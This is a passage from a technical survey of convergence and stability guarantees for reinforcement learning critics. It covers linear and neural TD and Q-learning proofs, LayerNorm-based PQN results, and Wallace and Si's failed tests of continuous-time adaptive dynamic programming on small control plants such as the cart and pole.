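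This criticism does not contradict the convergence theorem, which guarantees convergence but not an accurate limit. Zhang and colleagues also bound the error, and Manek and Kolter accept that bound as correct, but on the three-state example the bound is about 2,000 times the size of the true value function. Manek and Kolter's examples use specially chosen sampling distributions, so they do not show how often a modest penalty does harm.

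### Clipped targets

*Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (Chen, Clarke and Maguluri, 2023) does not use the ridge penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1, no true Q-value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The method clips the target network's estimates to this bound and trains on the clipped targets for $K$ steps before updating the target network. The paper gives an example in which the method diverges without clipping.

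Their theorem covers linear critics and a finite number of states and actions. The behaviour policy must try every action and keep returning to every state. After $T$ updates of the target network, the clipped estimate $\hat Q_T$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat Q_T-Q^*\|_\infty \le \frac{\mathcal{E}}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^T\|\hat Q_0-Q^*\|_\infty + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the largest error the critic can make when it fits a single Bellman update of a clipped estimate. For a tabular critic, $\mathcal{E}$ is zero and the method converges to the optimal Q-function $Q^*$. The amount of data needed for a sampling error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike the results on regularised fixed points, this bound limits the distance to $Q^*$.

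If $\mathcal{E}$ is large, clipping may do little more than stop the growth. In the two-state example with zero rewards, repeated regression with clipping starts from $w=1$, and the weight grows until the estimate for state 2 reaches the limit of 100. Both targets are then 99, so the best fit is $w=59.4$, and the weight stays there. The clipped estimates are 59.4 and 100, although both true values are zero.

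The theorem does not cover the example because the example's trajectories never return to state 1, but $\mathcal{E}$ for this critic would be 39.6 and the first term of the bound would be 3,960. Clipping also depends on discounting, because the limit $1/(1-\gamma)$ grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an undiscounted regulator with quadratic cost.

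### Longer returns and more features

An $n$-step return adds up $n$ observed rewards before using the critic's estimate, which then enters the target with a factor of $\gamma^n$. In the two-state example with equal sampling this changes $A$ to

$$A_n = \frac{5-6\gamma^n}{2},$$

which is positive at $\gamma=0.99$ once $n$ reaches 19. More generally, suppose no state is more than $\rho_n$ times as likely $n$ steps later as it is among the samples. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument for one-step learning then gives stability whenever $\gamma^{2n}\rho_n<1$. With finitely many states, all of which the learner samples, $\rho_n$ cannot exceed one over the smallest sampling probability, so a large enough $n$ always works. The bound guarantees stability from $n=35$ in this example, about twice the length that is actually necessary.

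Under a stabilising policy, the plant's dynamics can shrink future costs as a discount would. On the one-number pole, the gain 1.5 cuts the future cost to a quarter at each step. If the plant follows that gain after each of the three exploratory pushes, two-step returns are enough to make semi-gradient TD stable without a discount.

The returns must come from the policy being evaluated, or the learner must correct them with probability ratios. These ratios can add enough variance to harm performance, so Elelimy and colleagues use on-policy trajectories in Gradient PPO. Longer returns also contain more reward noise.

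Additional features can stabilise repeated regression by making each fit exact, as with Baird's critic, but the data must also cover the states that appear in the targets. If the learner records only the transition from state 1 to state 2 in the two-state example, one weight can fit the single target exactly, yet each round multiplies that weight by $1.98$. In 2024 Fengdi Che and colleagues proved that combining target networks with over-parameterised linear critics ensures convergence under a coverage condition of this kind, which complete episodes satisfy.

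### From evaluation to control

Policy iteration can still fail to converge when its policy evaluation step converges. In Bertsekas's example of policy oscillation, gradient TD finds the same weights as semi-gradient TD, so policy iteration still alternates between *stay* and *leave*.

Greedy-GQ applies gradient TD to Q-learning by descending a projected error for the optimal Bellman equation. That error is not convex in the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that the method is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, which may be far from $Q^*$.

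Tabular Q-learning has a stronger guarantee because its Bellman update is a contraction. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) surveys error bounds for noisy iterations of this type. With a small constant step size, the bound on mean squared error falls geometrically to a level proportional to the step size. With suitably decreasing step sizes, it falls like $1/k$ after $k$ iterations. A linear critic's projected update may not be a contraction under off-policy sampling, so these bounds do not automatically apply to it.

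Recent results on ordinary linear Q-learning leave the update unchanged and put conditions on exploration. In 2024 Sean Meyn proved that the weights stay bounded if the behaviour policy follows the current critic closely enough. In 2025 Xinyu Liu, Zixuan Xie and Shangtong Zhang proved a rate at which the weights converge to a bounded set. Their behaviour policy mixes a little random exploration with a preference for actions that have high estimated values, and adjusts that preference to the size of the weights. When the weights are large, the data therefore come mostly from the greedy policy whose value Q-learning is estimating.

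This does not contradict Baird's counterexample, which fixes the sampling proportions in advance. As in Gordon's result for SARSA, the weights may keep moving inside the set forever. Bounded weights also do not guarantee a stable plant, since a bounded critic can still produce a destabilising policy.

### Why practice kept semi-gradient methods

Elelimy and White (2026) note in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most deep reinforcement learning algorithms still use semi-gradient TD. Patterson and colleagues report that practitioners often complain that methods with convergence proofs are complex and perform poorly, and prefer off-policy TD with variance-reducing heuristics. Gradient TD adds a second set of weights and more settings to tune. With a linear critic, it reaches the same solution as TD whenever TD converges, so it is no more accurate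 in those cases.

Computation seems to be a smaller obstacle than it once was. In Elelimy and colleagues' implementation, Gradient PPO ran as many steps per second as PPO. The advantage in reward depends on the optimiser. Elelimy and White designed one that scales each weight's step by how strongly that weight affects the network's output. With this optimiser, a semi-gradient actor-critic matched or beat the gradient TD version on all seven MuJoCo tasks they tried. The semi-gradient and gradient forms of Q-learning also performed similarly on the five MinAtar games. Both forms used the new optimiser, so the comparison is more direct than the earlier one with PPO, but it measures reward, not how close a critic came to diverging.

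## Convergence proofs for neural networks

Most deep critics still learn by semi-gradient TD, although it can diverge when the critic is nonlinear. Some convergence proofs for deep methods cover only the tabular case. For example, *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) proves convergence for two tabular estimates in a finite problem. Proofs for neural networks require a very wide network, a suitable match between the network and the dynamics, or a normalisation layer. Most of these proofs are about evaluating one fixed policy.

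### Very wide networks

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, studied a critic with one hidden layer of $m$ units:

$$\hat Q_W(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i \max(0,\,W_i^\top x).$$

The vector $x$ has length 1 and encodes a state and an action. The output weights $b_i$ are random signs that never change, so training adjusts only the hidden weights $W_i$. After each TD step, the algorithm projects these weights back into a ball of radius $B$ around their starting values.

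A hidden unit is on when $W_i^\top x$ is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the critic is linear in its weights, with fixed features. Switching is rare in a wide network. Each $W_i$ starts with a length of about 1, and together the weights can move a Euclidean distance of at most $B$. With $B=10$ and 10,000 units, the root-mean-square movement per unit is at most 0.1, so a typical unit can switch only for inputs close to its boundary. Cai and colleagues assume that the data do not concentrate near any such boundary. TD then almost follows the linear rule, and it converges for the reason Tsitsiklis and Van Roy gave, which is that the samples come from the policy's stationary distribution.

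After $T$ samples, the averaged weights give a critic $\hat Q_{\text{out}}$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q_{\text{out}}-\hat Q_{\text{lin}})^2\big] \le \frac{16(B^2+\sigma^2)}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T} + O\big(B^3m^{-1/2}+B^{5/2}m^{-1/4}\big),$$

where $\hat Q_{\text{lin}}$ is the TD fixed point of the linearised critic and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the updates. The distance from $\hat Q_{\text{lin}}$ to the true Q-function is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the best error achievable in the ball. The constants are large. At $\gamma=0.99$ with $B^2+\sigma^2=1$, the first term falls below 0.01 only after about $2.6\times10^{14}$ samples. Doubling $B$, which lets the critic represent more functions, takes 1,024 times as many units to keep the last term constant.

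Cai and colleagues extend the result to Q-learning under a much stronger condition. For any two linearised critics in the ball, the mean squared difference over the exploration data must exceed $\gamma^2$ times the mean squared difference between their highest action values. Suppose the learner has two actions and explores them equally often, and two critics differ only in the value of the action they both prefer. The first mean is then half the second, so the condition fails once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.71. A richer class of critics is more likely to contain such a pair. Cai and colleagues call the condition strong and knew of no weaker one, even for linear Q-learning. They also prove that one form of policy gradient converges, using soft Q-learning, a version with a smoothed maximum.

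Later proofs have different rates and conditions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, report that Xu and Gu (2020) obtained an error term of order $m^{-1/6}$ for a network of width $m$, so halving that term takes a network 64 times as wide. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2023 proof covers deep Q-learning with a target network and gives an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for a replay buffer of size $N$. That proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q-function exactly and, according to Li and colleagues, that training starts near the solution.

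### Letting the features move

In Cai and colleagues' limit, the network's features stay fixed at their random initial values, although learning features is a main reason for using a deep network. A critic that receives camera images would have to estimate values from random combinations of pixels and would never develop a unit that responds to the pole's angle.

Mean-field analyses average the output over units, scaling it by $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$, so each unit must move by an amount that does not shrink with width to change the output noticeably. They then track how the distribution of the units' weights evolves. In 2020 Yufeng Zhang and colleagues used this approach to prove that TD and Q-learning with a wide two-layer network minimise the projected Bellman error and that the features converge to optimal ones. A 2021 sequel proves that an actor-critic method whose critic learns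 much faster than its actor converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite width and continuous time, though the features stay near their starting values.

Li and colleagues prove, without those limits, that features change during training in a network of finite width. Their problems last $H$ steps, the observations lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the values depend on unknown quadratic functions of the observation. The learner explores with random actions and takes one gradient step for each copy of the target network. The first informative step turns the hidden weights towards the relevant quadratic function and produces a quadratic response $2(d+1)$ times as large as the response from training only the output layer for one step.

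An inaccurate critic at one time step can then supply a useful target for the step before it. The prediction error decays exponentially in $K/(Hd)$, where $K$ is the number of updates, apart from errors due to sampling and network width and shifts that are equal for all actions. If the learner then follows the greedy policy, its average loss per episode over $T$ episodes falls as $T^{-1/3}$.

The construction also removes the usual causes of divergence. Each time step has its own network, so no weight can raise its own training target as the shared weight does in Baird's counterexample. Whatever the learner does, the next observation is almost uniformly distributed, with no region more than 1.5 times as likely as under uniform sampling. A plant that the controller steers towards a target state has neither property.

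### Conditions on the network and the dynamics

Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, let the features move and ask which networks and dynamics rule out the spiral of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. They consider a fixed policy, finitely many states, on-policy data and infinitesimal steps. Let $V$ be the vector of estimates, $V^\pi$ the true values and $G$ the matrix of derivatives of $V$ with respect to the weights $\theta$. Then

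$$\dot\theta = -G^\top A\,(V-V^\pi), \qquad A = D(I-\gamma P),$$

where $P$ holds the transition probabilities and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the stationary ones.

Their first result concerns homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^h$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. It implies $G\theta = hV$, so

$$\tfrac12\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta\|^2 = -h\,V^\top A(V-V^\pi) \le -h\,\|V\|\big[(1-\gamma)\|V\|-\|r\|\big],$$

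where $r$ is the vector of expected rewards and the norms on the right are weighted by the stationary distribution. The weights therefore shrink whenever $\|V\|$ exceeds $\|r\|/(1-\gamma)$. The spiral critic lacks this protection because it can hardly move towards zero at all.

Brandfonbrener and Bruna conclude that the estimates keep returning to about this size or below. To prove that the estimates stay bounded, they also assume that large weights produce large estimates. ReLU networks generally violate this assumption, since two units with the same input weights and opposite output weights cancel however large their weights are. The bound is also loose, because a critic that outputs zero everywhere satisfies it. Adding a linear part to the network bounds the error itself by $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the error of the best linear fit. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor is 200, compared with 100 in the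 standard bound for linear TD.

Dynamics are reversible if, in the long run, the system moves from any state $s$ to $s'$ as often as from $s'$ to $s$. The matrix $A$ is then symmetric. Yann Ollivier proved in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies* (2018) that TD is ordinary gradient descent in this case, even with a nonlinear critic and no discounting. It therefore cannot spiral outwards, although it may stop at a local minimum.

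Brandfonbrener and Bruna show that nearly reversible dynamics are enough if the network is well conditioned. Write $A=S+R$, where $S$ is the symmetric part and $R$ the antisymmetric part that makes the estimates rotate. Let $e=V-V^\pi$ and $K=GG^\top$. Since $2xy=x^2+y^2-(x-y)^2$,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,e^\top S e = -2(Se)^\top K(Ae) = -\big(\|Se\|_K^2+\|Ae\|_K^2-\|Re\|_K^2\big),$$

where $\|y\|_K^2=y^\top Ky$. The error falls if the first two terms outweigh the third. This holds for every $e$ if the condition number of $K$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, stays below

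$$\rho = \min_{y\neq0}\frac{\|Sy\|^2+\|Ay\|^2}{\|Ry\|^2}.$$

The estimates then converge to the true values from any starting weights. For the spiral example's three-state ring at $\gamma=0.99$, $\rho$ is about 7.2. The spiral critic has only one weight, so $K$ has rank one and its condition number is infinite.

In their simulations, the spiral critic converged once they added enough backward transitions to the ring. It also converged with three-step returns, because three of the ring's 60-degree turns add up to 180 degrees, which puts the target on the opposite side of zero and moves the critic inwards.

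Both conditions are hard to meet in control. $K$ has full rank only if the network has at least as many weights as there are states, and the cart and pole has infinitely many states. Its dynamics are also not reversible, because a cart moving right cannot return to its previous position while still moving right. Brandfonbrener and Bruna also show that weaker conditions would need some other restriction. Whenever $A$ has a non-real eigenvalue, there is a critic that diverges even though it can move its estimates in all but one direction.

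### Splitting instability into two terms

Neither approach handles arbitrary off-policy data. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, address such data by adding a normalisation layer to the network. Their analysis starts from the expected update $\mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla Q(x)]$, where $\delta=r+\gamma Q(x')-Q(x)$ is the TD error. Differentiating this update with respect to the weights gives its Jacobian $J$. By the product rule, for any direction $v$ in weight space,

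$$v^\top J v = \underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top\nabla Q(x'))(v^\top\nabla Q(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(v^\top\nabla Q(x))^2\big]}_{\text{off-policy term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,v^\top\nabla^2Q(x)\,v\big]}_{\text{nonlinear term}}.$$

If this quantity is negative for every direction and all weights, the expected update always points towards the fixed point, and TD converges with suitable step sizes. For a linear critic, the nonlinear term is zero and the off-policy term is $-v^\top Av$, where $A$ is the matrix that determined stability in the two-state example. That term is negative with on-policy data but may not be with off-policy data.

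### What normalisation bounds

LayerNorm rescales the outputs of a hidden layer separately for each input. It subtracts their mean and divides by their spread, and in Gallici and colleagues' scaling the resulting vector has length at most 1. Their critic is

$$Q(x) = w^\top\sigma\big(\text{LayerNorm}(\sigma_0(Mx))\big),$$

with $k$ hidden units, hidden weights $M$, output weights $w$ and smooth activation functions $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma$. The function $\sigma$ is zero at zero and has slope at most $L$.

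The derivative of $Q$ with respect to $w$ is the normalised feature vector after $\sigma$, whose length is at most $L$ in every state. For a direction $v_w$ in the output weights, let $z=|v_w^\top\nabla_wQ(x)|$. Each transition then contributes at most

$$\gamma L\|v_w\|\,z - z^2 \le \Big(\frac{\gamma L\|v_w\|}{2}\Big)^2$$

to the off-policy term, because the left side is largest at $z=\gamma L\|v_w\|/2$. This limit holds for each transition separately, so it does not depend on how often the learner samples each one. In the two-state example, by contrast, the feature is twice as large in state 2 as in state 1.

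The bounds on the remaining terms shrink as the network's width $k$ grows. The off-policy term in the hidden weights is at most of order $1/k$. The second derivatives of $Q$ are of order $1/\sqrt k$, and normalisation together with bounded output weights keeps the TD error bounded, so the bound on the nonlinear term shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$. Making the network 100 times as wide reduces this bound by a factor of 10.

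The upper bound for the output weights is still positive, about $0.245\|v_w\|^2$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=1$. LayerNorm limits the length of the feature vectors but not the angle between them. If two feature vectors of length 1 are 60 degrees apart and every sample is a transition from the first to the second, the off-policy term reaches 0.245 when $v_w$ is the second vector. TD does not diverge in this example even though it violates the condition, which is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Gallici and colleagues therefore reject a 2023 claim by Yang Yue and colleagues that LayerNorm alone is enough.

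They cover the remainder with an $\ell^2$ (ridge) penalty. The update subtracts $\eta(\gamma L/2)^2w$ from the output weights' step and $(\eta-1)M$ from the hidden weights' step, for some $\eta>1$. This gives

$$v^\top Jv \le (1-\eta)\Big[\Big(\frac{\gamma L}{2}\Big)^2\|v_w\|^2+\|v_M\|^2\Big] + O\Big(\frac{\|v\|^2}{\sqrt k}\Big),$$

which is negative once the network is wide enough. The proof shows that a sufficient width exists but does not calculate it.

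### The limit of the regularised rule

Gallici and colleagues point out that a strong penalty pulls the TD fixed point towards zero. The problem is more severe under their theorem's own conditions. If all the weights are zero, the hidden units have equal outputs, so LayerNorm and $\sigma$ return zero, and the penalty and every derivative of $Q$ are also zero. Zero weights are therefore a fixed point whatever the rewards are. If $v^\top Jv$ is always negative, there can be no other fixed point. So if the permitted set of weights includes zero, as a ball around the origin does, the theorem guarantees convergence to a critic whose value estimates are all zero.

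The proof also assumes that the weights stay in a compact set, which may require projection. Gallici and colleagues call projection a formality because a large enough set would contain all the updates of a stable method. But the required network width depends on the set's bounds, so a larger set may need a wider network. The step sizes must shrink at suitable rates, as in the linear theorems, and the sampling distribution must stay fixed. In Q-learning, however, that distribution changes with the policy.

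In a test on Baird's counterexample, a critic with 16 hidden units converged with LayerNorm and a small $\ell^2$ penalty. LayerNorm contributed most of the stability but was not enough without the penalty, and the penalty alone made little difference. The combination can therefore prevent divergence in a small network, but the test cannot establish whether the limit is accurate in general, because every true value in Baird's problem is zero.

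### Results of PQN

Gallici and colleagues built PQN, a Q-learning method that replaces the target network with normalisation and the large replay buffer with fresh data from many copies of the environment running in parallel. They compared it with PPO and Rainbow on Atari games. Rainbow is a more complex method that uses both a replay buffer and a target network. Atari-10 is a set of ten games chosen to predict the median score on all 57 Atari games.

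| Method | Frames (millions) | Training hours | Atari-10 score | Median, 57 games | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 200 | 2.5 | 165 | – | – |
| PQN | 200 | 1 | 191 | – | – |
| PQN | 400 | 2 | 243 | 245 | 40 |
| Rainbow | 200 | 100 | 239 | 230 | 43 |

PQN matched Rainbow in a fiftieth of the time but used twice as many frames. Under a harder protocol, in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action, PQN needed 800 million frames to overtake Rainbow. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, a recurrent version of PQN scored 16% after a billion steps, against 15.3% for recurrent PPO.

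These runs support normalisation as a practical tool, since removing LayerNorm lowered the Atari scores considerably. They test the theorem less strongly, because Gallici and colleagues needed no $\ell^2$ penalty outside Baird's problem, so the runs lacked a term on which the proof depends. The Atari runs also used a constant step size. The settings listed for the recurrent Craftax agent use BatchNorm, which normalises across a batch of inputs, and the theorem does not cover it. Using BatchNorm throughout the network lowered the Atari scores. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-examines that failure by varying whether the network uses batch statistics or running averages when it acts and when it computes targets.

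The Atari runs also barely test the off-policy bound. The share of random actions falls from 100% to 0.1% during training, and *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) describes PQN's data as on-policy. PQN did far better with multi-step returns than with the one-step targets in the theorem, and longer returns can stabilise learning on their own. In a harder test of the bound, Gallici and colleagues kept at least 70% of actions random on Atari-10. PQN still learned, but its final policy was worse.

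### From a convergent critic to a stable plant

Of the six guarantees, these proofs mainly address bounded weights and convergence, and they give both in weaker form. Cai and colleagues enforce bounded weights by projection, and Gallici and colleagues assume them. Brandfonbrener and Bruna use the dynamics to bound the estimates, but for most networks they show only that the estimates keep returning to a bounded size. The convergence proofs usually cover the critic for one policy, and the critic may converge to values far from the true ones. In the exceptions, such as the mean-field actor-critic result, the algorithm reaches a good policy, but only in an idealised limit or a specially constructed problem.

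Regulation also conflicts with some of the assumptions about data. A stabilised, noise-free plant settles at a single point, so under its stationary distribution every input lies on the boundary of some possible hidden unit, which violates Cai and colleagues' condition. Gallici and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their analysis lets the engineer choose the sampling distribution.

None of the proofs bounds the plant's state. Even a critic that converged to the exact discounted values would not guarantee stability, because exact policy iteration with a discounted cost can replace a stabilising policy with an unstable one.

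## Tests of adaptive dynamic programming on small control problems

The stability proofs for nonlinear ADP assume enough basis functions and enough excitation, without specifying how much is enough. Wallace and Si (2023), in *Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*, tested four algorithms that have such proofs on two small simulated plants. All four worked on one plant when the critic contained exactly the right terms and the exploration noise was modest, but none produced a usable controller for the other, a cart and pole.

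### The four algorithms

All four are for continuous-time systems that are affine in the control, and their critics put adjustable weights on fixed features.

- Integral reinforcement learning, which Draguna Vrabie and Frank Lewis published in 2009, runs the current policy, fits a critic to the measured costs, improves the policy and collects fresh data for the next round.
- Synchronous policy iteration, Vamvoudakis and Lewis's online method, adapts the critic and actor continuously while the plant runs.
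- Robust ADP, by Jiang and Jiang, records one trajectory under a stabilising policy with added noise and reuses it in every round to fit the critic and actor together.
- Continuous-time value iteration, which Tao Bian and Zhong-Ping Jiang published in 2022, also records one trajectory, then computes its weights offline by solving differential equations.

Each of the four algorithms has a theorem guaranteeing that, with enough basis functions, its final value function and policy come within any chosen tolerance of the optimum. For integral reinforcement learning and robust ADP, every intermediate policy is also stabilising. Wallace and Si found that most later continuous-time work builds on at least one of them, and that papers usually test their methods only on linear plants or two-state plants with known solutions.

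### A two-state plant with a known solution

The first plant has two states and one input, and its optimal value function and policy are

$$V^*(x) = \tfrac12x_1^2+x_2^2+x_2^4, \qquad u^*(x) = -\sin(x_1)\,(x_2+2x_2^3).$$

Wallace and Si started each algorithm from 80 states on a grid. They used sine waves of amplitude 5, 10 and 20 as exploration noise for the three algorithms that accept it. Linearising their equations about the target equilibrium gives eigenvalues of $-0.75\pm0.66i$, so the plant returns from small displacements without any control. They describe this equilibrium as unstable, which makes the test sound harder than it is.

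In the first test, the critic used only the three terms of $V^*$. At the two lower noise levels, nearly all runs found the optimal weights. Integral reinforcement learning was accurate to within $10^{-9}$ in every run. At the highest noise level, robust ADP's weights were off by 6.77 on average, compared with a length of 1.5 for the correct weight vector. Continuous-time value iteration had trouble converging at that level until Wallace and Si added a small, slower wave to the noise.

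They then added a redundant term, $x_1x_2$, whose correct weight is zero. Integral reinforcement learning and synchronous policy iteration still found the solution. At the highest noise level, continuous-time value iteration no longer converged from every starting state, and small adjustments to the noise did not fix this.

For a more realistic test, they gave the critic seven terms but left out $x_2^4$, since a designer would not normally know which terms the solution contains. These seven terms can still match $V^*$ to within about 0.27 on the test square, where $V^*$ reaches 2.5. The algorithms failed in different ways:

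- The weights of integral reinforcement learning oscillated for ten rounds and then began to diverge.
- Robust ADP's weights converged in each run, but to values that depended on the starting state.
- Synchronous policy iteration kept the plant stable for about 35 seconds in a run from $(1,1)$, after which the state diverged. Runs from other starting states also diverged.
- The weights of continuous-time value iteration diverged for every noise signal and learning time that Wallace and Si tried.

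In the plotted run, the final critics from integral reinforcement learning and robust ADP were not positive definite, so neither could serve as a Lyapunov function.

### Why a small error can ruin the weights

Three of the algorithms find their weights by solving linear equations built from the data. The condition number of such a system is the most that its matrix can stretch a vector divided by the least that it can stretch one of the same length. It limits how much the equations can magnify a relative error in the data. For example, the equations

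$$w_1+w_2=2, \qquad w_1+1.001\,w_2=2.001$$

have the solution $(1,1)$ and a condition number of about 4,000. Changing 2.001 to 2.002 moves the solution to $(0,2)$. The two weights have nearly the same effect in both equations, so the data hardly distinguish them.

Integral reinforcement learning has this problem because it adds no noise, so its controller moves the state toward the target while learning continues. At a distance of 0.1 from the target, a fourth-power term is only 1% of a squared term, and at 0.01 it is 0.01%. In one run with the exact critic, the condition number rose from about 10 in the first round to almost 10,000 in the fifth.

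The table gives average condition numbers for the two-state plant and values from representative runs for the cart and pole. Continuous-time value iteration has two rows because it inverts two matrices. Its values are for the lowest noise level.

| Algorithm | Exact terms | One redundant term | Seven terms, one missing | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral reinforcement learning | about $10^5$ | $5.6\times10^5$ | $5.8\times10^{11}$ | about $10^6$ |
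| Robust ADP | about 10 | about 20 | 155 | above $10^8$ |
| Value iteration, critic | 208 | 366 | $6.2\times10^4$ | $7.8\times10^5$ |
| Value iteration, other weights | about $7\times10^6$ | $6.9\times10^6$ | $1.06\times10^7$ | $5.2\times10^{13}$ |

The missing term accounts for only part of the rise from $5.6\times10^5$ to $5.8\times10^{11}$. The critic also grew from four terms to seven, and the number of rounds increased from five to fifteen, so more of the data came from near the target.

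A high condition number makes the computed weights inaccurate only if the equations contain errors. Standard computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, and a condition number of $5.6\times10^5$ can make about six of them unreliable. The rest are enough for the $10^{-9}$ accuracy in the test with the redundant term, where the critic could represent the solution exactly. When a term is missing, the equations may be off by several per cent. Robust ADP's condition number of 155 is modest, but it can turn a 1% error in the equations into a 155% error in the weights, which could allow inconsistent results.

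The theorems do not rule out poor conditioning. Integral reinforcement learning needs sample times at which its matrix has full rank, and robust ADP needs the data to excite every weight by at least some positive amount $\delta$. Any positive $\delta$ can work in exact arithmetic, but a very small one gives a huge condition number. Adding basis functions reduces the approximation error, as the theorems require, but the same trajectory data must then determine more weights. Wallace and Si conclude that poor conditioning can ruin the approximation long before there are enough basis functions for the theorems to apply.

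Tuning integral reinforcement learning did not solve the problem. Fitting seven weights takes at least seven equations per round, so the number of samples could not be cut much below ten. Shortening the recording made successive samples more alike, and adding rounds meant using more data from near the target.

### Excitation against stability

Synchronous policy iteration solves no linear equations, so it avoids this conditioning problem. It still needs the plant's state to vary enough for the weights to be identified. In the seven-term test, exploration noise with an amplitude of about 3.5 or more eventually made the state diverge, while at lower amplitudes the weights stopped changing. Noise that faded over time gave much the same results. Wallace and Si found no setting that both provided enough excitation and kept the plant stable.

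The conflict arises because exploration noise enters the plant in the same place as a disturbance, so a good controller suppresses both. Stronger noise can overcome this, but it may also push the plant out of the region where the policy stabilises it.

In *Integral Performance Approximation for Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Control*, Wallace and Si (2025) later measured how much a simulated hypersonic aircraft suppresses noise added to its controls. At the frequency where the most noise got through, it reached the flight-path angle at about a twentieth of its original size. Below 0.1 or above 2.5 radians per second, less than a hundredth got through.

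### The cart and pole

For the cart and pole, the 2023 tests used a critic with the ten quadratic terms. Robust ADP and continuous-time value iteration also used an actor with 24 linear and cubic terms. The starting policy, an LQR controller designed for the linearised plant, kept the pole up even with exploration noise of amplitude 5, which moved the cart by about 3 metres and the pole by about 20 degrees.

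None of the algorithms made a usable improvement on this starting policy. Integral reinforcement learning ran without trouble for two rounds, which was too few to converge, but from the third round on its policies let the pole fall. Robust ADP never produced a stabilising controller, and the weights of continuous-time value iteration diverged.

Synchronous policy iteration barely changed its weights. The speed at which its critic corrects an error is at most proportional to

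$$\frac{\|\sigma\|^2}{(1+\|\sigma\|^2)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the rate of change of the features along the trajectory. When $\|\sigma\|$ is large, this speed falls roughly as $1/\|\sigma\|^2$, so more violent motion can slow learning down. Raising the learning gain a hundredfold did not help. Noise with an amplitude of 7.5 did not help either, and stronger noise destabilised the plant.

### How much the failures prove

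The tests cover four algorithms on two plants, with settings chosen by one team. They leave out discrete-time ADP, which Wallace and Si credit with successes in helicopter control and powered prostheses.

Wallace and Si found no settings that made the published actor update for synchronous policy iteration work, so they used a modified update from the code for an earlier version of the method. The original stability and convergence theorems do not cover this update, so the divergence after 35 seconds does not contradict them. The slow learning on the cart and pole is harder to attribute to the modified update, because the critic's update was unchanged.

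Wallace and Si also tested integral reinforcement learning under harder conditions than those of its original demonstration. Vrabie and Lewis had collected data from several random starting states in each round, which keeps the data informative. Wallace and Si used a single trajectory because an engineer generally cannot restart a real plant at will during online learning.

The exploration signal on the cart and pole was a single sine wave, which may have contributed to the poor conditioning. Once a linear plant settles into its response to one sine wave, all ten quadratic terms are combinations of three functions of time (a constant, a sine and a cosine), which are too few to determine ten weights. The initial motion and the plant's nonlinearity add some variety, but a sum of many sine waves would have added more.

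Robust ADP may also have been handicapped by its initial policy. In the published settings, its policy updates start from zero actor weights, a policy that never pushes, even though a stabilising policy generated the data. The simulated cart and pole has no friction, so its energy changes only through the work done by the push. Near the upright position, the energy is a combination of the critic's quadratic terms, and the work corresponds to one of the actor's terms. The effects of these terms are therefore hard to separate in the first round, however rich the data. If the code follows these settings, this run also violated the theorem's requirement that the first policy be stabilising.

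The 2025 paper includes a cleaner test on a different two-state plant, which is unstable without control. Its optimal value function is $\tfrac12x_1^2+x_2^2$. All four algorithms found the correct weights with a three-term critic. Wallace and Si then added five redundant terms, so the critic could still represent the solution exactly, and all four failed. Integral reinforcement learning diverged after two rounds, synchronous policy iteration destabilised the plant after about seven seconds, robust ADP converged to the wrong weights, and continuous-time value iteration diverged. These algorithms can therefore fail even when the critic has every term it needs. This retest is not an independent replication, because the same researchers ran it and again used a single sine wave as exploration noise.

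### Designs based on Kleinman's method

Wallace and Si's own designs give up some generality to recover Kleinman's guarantees. They describe one in *A New, Physics-Informed Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Performance Guarantees* (2024) and another, integral performance approximation (IPA), in the 2025 paper. Both use a purely quadratic critic, $x^\top Px$, and require a stabilising starting policy and a model $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$ of the plant.

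The model need not be exact. Over each time interval, the algorithm takes the measured change in $x^\top Px$, subtracts the change the model predicts for the recorded input, and adds the change the linearised model predicts under the current policy. It chooses $P$ so that the result equals minus the cost over the interval. If the model is exact, the measured and predicted changes for the recorded input cancel, leaving the Lyapunov equation from Kleinman's method. If $f$ is wrong, the difference between them provides a correction. Errors in $g$ do not cancel in the same way, and the policy update also uses the modelled $g$.

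According to the theorems, this procedure reproduces, near the target, the sequence that Kleinman's method would compute from the real plant's linearisation, so Kleinman's guarantees also apply there. The theorems do not give the size of the region in which this holds. The 2024 method produces a linear gain, so in the limit it recovers the LQR controller for the correct linearisation. IPA also adjusts the gain as $g(x)$ changes with the state.

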